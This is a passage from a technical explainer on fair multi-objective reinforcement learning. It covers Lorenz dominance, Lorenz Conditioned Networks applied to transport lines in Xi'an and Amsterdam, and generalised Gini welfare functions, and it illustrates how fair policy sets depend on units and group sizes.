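A board might accept fairness as a goal without accepting the p-means. Lorenz dominance, which economists use to compare income distributions, relies only on the assumptions that more reward is better, that stakeholders are interchangeable, and that transferring reward from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them (the Pigou–Dalton principle).

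To apply it, sort a policy's rewards from lowest to highest and take running totals. The result is the policy's Lorenz vector:

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \big(v_{(1)},\ v_{(1)}+v_{(2)},\ \dots,\ v_{(1)}+\cdots+v_{(N)}\big)$$

The first entry of a policy's Lorenz vector is what the worst-off stakeholder gets, the second is what the two worst-off get together, and the last is the total for all stakeholders. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's.

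| Policy | Rewards | Sorted | Lorenz vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | (1, 10) | (1, 11) |
| B | (7, 3) | (3, 7) | (3, 10) |
| C | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 8) |
| D | (1, 6) | (1, 6) | (1, 7) |

The Lorenz front is the set of policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates. Here it consists of A, B and C, because each of them Lorenz-dominates D and none of the three Lorenz-dominates another.

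Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, applied the idea to sequential decisions. They rely on a theorem that links the running totals to such transfers. One policy Lorenz-dominates another exactly when a series of these transfers and plain improvements leads from the second to the first. For example, starting from D, moving 2 units from group 2 to group 1 gives (3, 4), and adding one more unit to group 1 gives C.

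Every p-mean with a finite $p$ below 1 increases with each step in such a series, so the policy that maximizes it is always on the Lorenz front. But a policy on the Lorenz front may not maximize any of these p-means. For example, a fifth policy worth (5, 3.2) would be on the Lorenz front, although either B or C has a higher p-mean for every $p$.

Lorenz dominance also removes the policy worth (10.1, 0), which was on the Pareto front even though it left group 2 with nothing in exchange for a tiny gain to group 1. It is removed because its Lorenz vector, (0, 10.1), is lower than A's in both entries. But a policy worth (12, 0) would stay, because no other policy has as high a total. Lorenz dominance therefore removes waste and needless inequality, but it keeps extreme inequality if the total is high enough.

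#### Is the Lorenz front small?

The Lorenz front can be much smaller than the Pareto front. Perny and colleagues use a version of the earlier example in which rewards double at each choice. With 20 choices, the Pareto front contains 1,048,576 outcomes, but the Lorenz front contains only the two most equal ones, (524,287, 524,288) and (524,288, 524,287).

A small change to the example undoes this. If each unit gained by the worse-off objective takes two units from the better-off one, the outcomes might be (0, 24), (1, 22), (2, 20) and (3, 18). The smaller reward rises along the list while the total falls, so no outcome Lorenz-dominates another. With more choices, the Lorenz front also grows exponentially.

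Like the Pareto front, the Lorenz front can be approximated with a smaller set of policies. For a version of this second example with 30 states before the end, four policies cover the Lorenz front to within 5%, while the Pareto front needs 15. Perny and colleagues also show how to write the running totals as linear constraints, so that linear programming can search for fair policies directly. On random problems with 50 states, five actions and three objectives, the direct search took 5.4 seconds at a tolerance of 5%, compared with 265.7 seconds for approximating the Pareto front and then filtering it.

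### Learning fair policies for a transport line

Those problems were small and had known transition probabilities. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) applies Lorenz dominance to the design of public transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam. The agent moves across a grid of the city, with 841 cells for Xi'an and 1,645 for Amsterdam, and its path becomes the line. The researchers divide the cells into between two and ten groups by house price. Each group's reward is the share of its travel demand that the line satisfies.

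Their method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN), trains one neural network that takes the current state, the number of steps left and a desired reward for each group. It learns by imitation:

1. Store complete runs with the rewards they earned.
2. Train the network to repeat the actions in the stored runs when it receives those rewards as its target.
3. Pick a good run, raise its rewards a little and give the network the result as a new target.
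4. Store the new runs and discard those furthest from the current Lorenz front, with a penalty for runs that crowd together. Repeat from step 2.

An earlier method, Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), does the same with the Pareto front. The number of undominated runs grows quickly with the number of groups, so PCN has more and more behaviours to imitate.

In Xi'an, PCN and LCN both returned fewer than ten policies with up to three groups. With ten groups, PCN returned more than 60, while LCN still returned fewer than ten. LCN had higher Sen welfare (total reward multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index of inequality) for every number of groups, which is unsurprising because it searches for policies of this kind. More strikingly, LCN also had a larger hypervolume than PCN with more than four groups, and higher expected utility with more than six.

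A Lorenz front is part of the Pareto front, so its hypervolume cannot be larger. LCN achieved a larger hypervolume than PCN because PCN failed to find much of the Pareto front, and PCN might have matched LCN with more training. All methods were trained for 30,000 steps, while a third method in the comparison had more than 200,000 in its original tests on larger problems. The result is good evidence that a smaller set of policies is easier to learn when training is limited, but not that the discarded policies were worthless.

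The weakness with extreme policies also appeared in the imitation step. Neither (8, 0) nor (3, 4) Lorenz-dominates the other, so a learner aiming for the whole Lorenz front treats both as good examples. Michailidis and colleagues therefore tried a single target for all runs. One variant divides the highest total of any run equally among the groups, which for the programme would turn A into (5.5, 5.5). It had better expected utility with more than five groups, but above six groups its set of policies grew almost as large as PCN's. Another variant, which uses the average of the undominated runs as the target, kept the set small.

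#### A dial for strictness

A board that finds Lorenz dominance too strict can relax it. Michailidis and colleagues compare policies by a blend of the sorted rewards $\sigma(\mathbf{v})$ and the Lorenz vector:

$$\lambda\,\sigma(\mathbf{v}) + (1-\lambda)\,L(\mathbf{v})$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is Lorenz dominance. As $\lambda$ rises to 1, the preference for equality weakens and the set of undominated policies can only grow, though it always stays within the Pareto front. In the programme, the policy worth (10.1, 0) returns to the set once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.9. D never returns, because even at $\lambda = 1$ the comparison ignores which group gets which reward, and A's sorted rewards are at least as high as D's.

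Two lines that the method designed for three groups show the effect of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, one line gave the groups rewards, multiplied by 10,000, of 52, 61 and 47. With $\lambda = 1$, another line gave them 33, 63 and 50. The second line gives the first group 19 less than the first line does, and the other groups 2 and 3 more. Lorenz dominance rules out the second line, but the relaxed version admits it because its best-off group gets more than the first line's best-off group.

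### Weighting people by their rank

Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reach a set of fair policies from another direction. They use generalised Gini functions, which sort the rewards and give the largest weight to the lowest:

$$\phi(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_i \omega_i\, v_{(i)}, \qquad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \cdots > \omega_N > 0$$

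Earlier work trained one policy for one list of weights. Siddique and colleagues train a single network for all lists, so that after training a user can choose how much the worst-off should count. In the programme, let $w$ be the weight on the lower reward and $1-w$ the weight on the higher. A is best for $w$ between 0.5 and 0.6, B between 0.6 and 0.75, and C above 0.75, while D is never best.

The paper states that the best policy for any such function belongs to the convex coverage set, which would let methods built for weighted sums find it. In the programme, this is true only if the board may randomise. With $w = 0.9$, C scores 4, but the convex coverage set of deterministic policies is A, B and D, and the best of these scores 3.4. If the board may randomise, the mix of B and D that gives each group 4.33 does better than C, and lies on an edge between two corners of the front. The published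 proof shows that there is a suitable policy for each possible ordering of the stakeholders, but not that one policy is suitable for every ordering.

The learning method modifies the envelope Q-learning of Yang and colleagues and has three versions, each building on the last. The first chooses actions using the Gini function instead of a weighted sum. The second also gives the network the rewards collected so far as an input, so that it can favour whoever has received least. The third also randomises its actions.

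They tested these versions on three problems: protecting sea otters and the endangered abalone that the otters eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products. In all three, their methods had higher Gini scores than envelope Q-learning, PCN and another standard method. The comparison favours their methods because the others do not optimise for those scores. The randomised version also had the highest hypervolume on every problem, though in advertising its lead over envelope Q-learning (10.62 against 10.55) was much smaller than the variation between runs.

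However, the sets are not especially small. For the advertisements, the three versions returned between 48 and 52 policies on average, about as many as ordinary envelope Q-learning. For the two species, they returned between 7 and 15, compared with 6 for envelope Q-learning. Restricting a search to fair policies does not shorten the list unless the method also removes near-duplicates, as the tolerance $\alpha$ does in a portfolio.

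### What each set takes for granted

For the programme's deterministic policies, the reductions come out as follows:

| Set | What it assumes about the two groups | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | nothing | A, B, C, D | none |
| Lorenz front | interchangeable, with comparable units; transfers to the worse-off are good | A, B, C | D |
| Best for some Gini weights | the same, and welfare is a weighted sum by rank | A, B, C | D |
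| p-mean portfolio, $\alpha = 0.9$ | interchangeable, with a common unit and zero; a loss of 10% is acceptable | B, C | A, D |
| Weighted-sum portfolio, $\alpha = 0.95$ | any weights are possible; a loss of 5% is acceptable | A, D | B, C |

The fairness-based sets depend heavily on the units. If the programme again recorded group 1's rewards in units twice as large, B's Lorenz vector would become (3, 6.5) and dominate the other three. The Lorenz front would shrink to B, which would also be a complete p-mean portfolio by itself. The Pareto front would not change, and neither would the weighted-sum portfolio, because new units only change which weights select each policy.

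A very small fair set may therefore mean that one policy really is fairer than the rest, or that somebody picked a convenient unit. Before relying on such a set, a board could recompute it under a few plausible exchange rates between the groups and keep every policy that appears in any of the resulting sets.

Unequal group sizes have a simpler remedy. If the rewards are averages per person and group 2 has three times as many people, the board can enter it as three stakeholders with the same reward. A becomes (10, 1, 1, 1) and D becomes (1, 6, 6, 6). C now Lorenz-dominates A and B, but not D, which has the highest total, so the Lorenz front consists of C and D. For a p-mean portfolio, entering extra stakeholders adds little burden because they do not affect the bound on its size. The remedy does not help with claims unrelated to group size, such as compensation for past harm.

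The fairness-based sets also do not suit stakeholders who can refuse to take part. When group 2 could get 3.5 on its own, bargaining led to D, which the Lorenz front, the Gini functions and the p-mean portfolio all leave out. If the board published only one of these sets, the two groups would never see the policy they would have agreed on.
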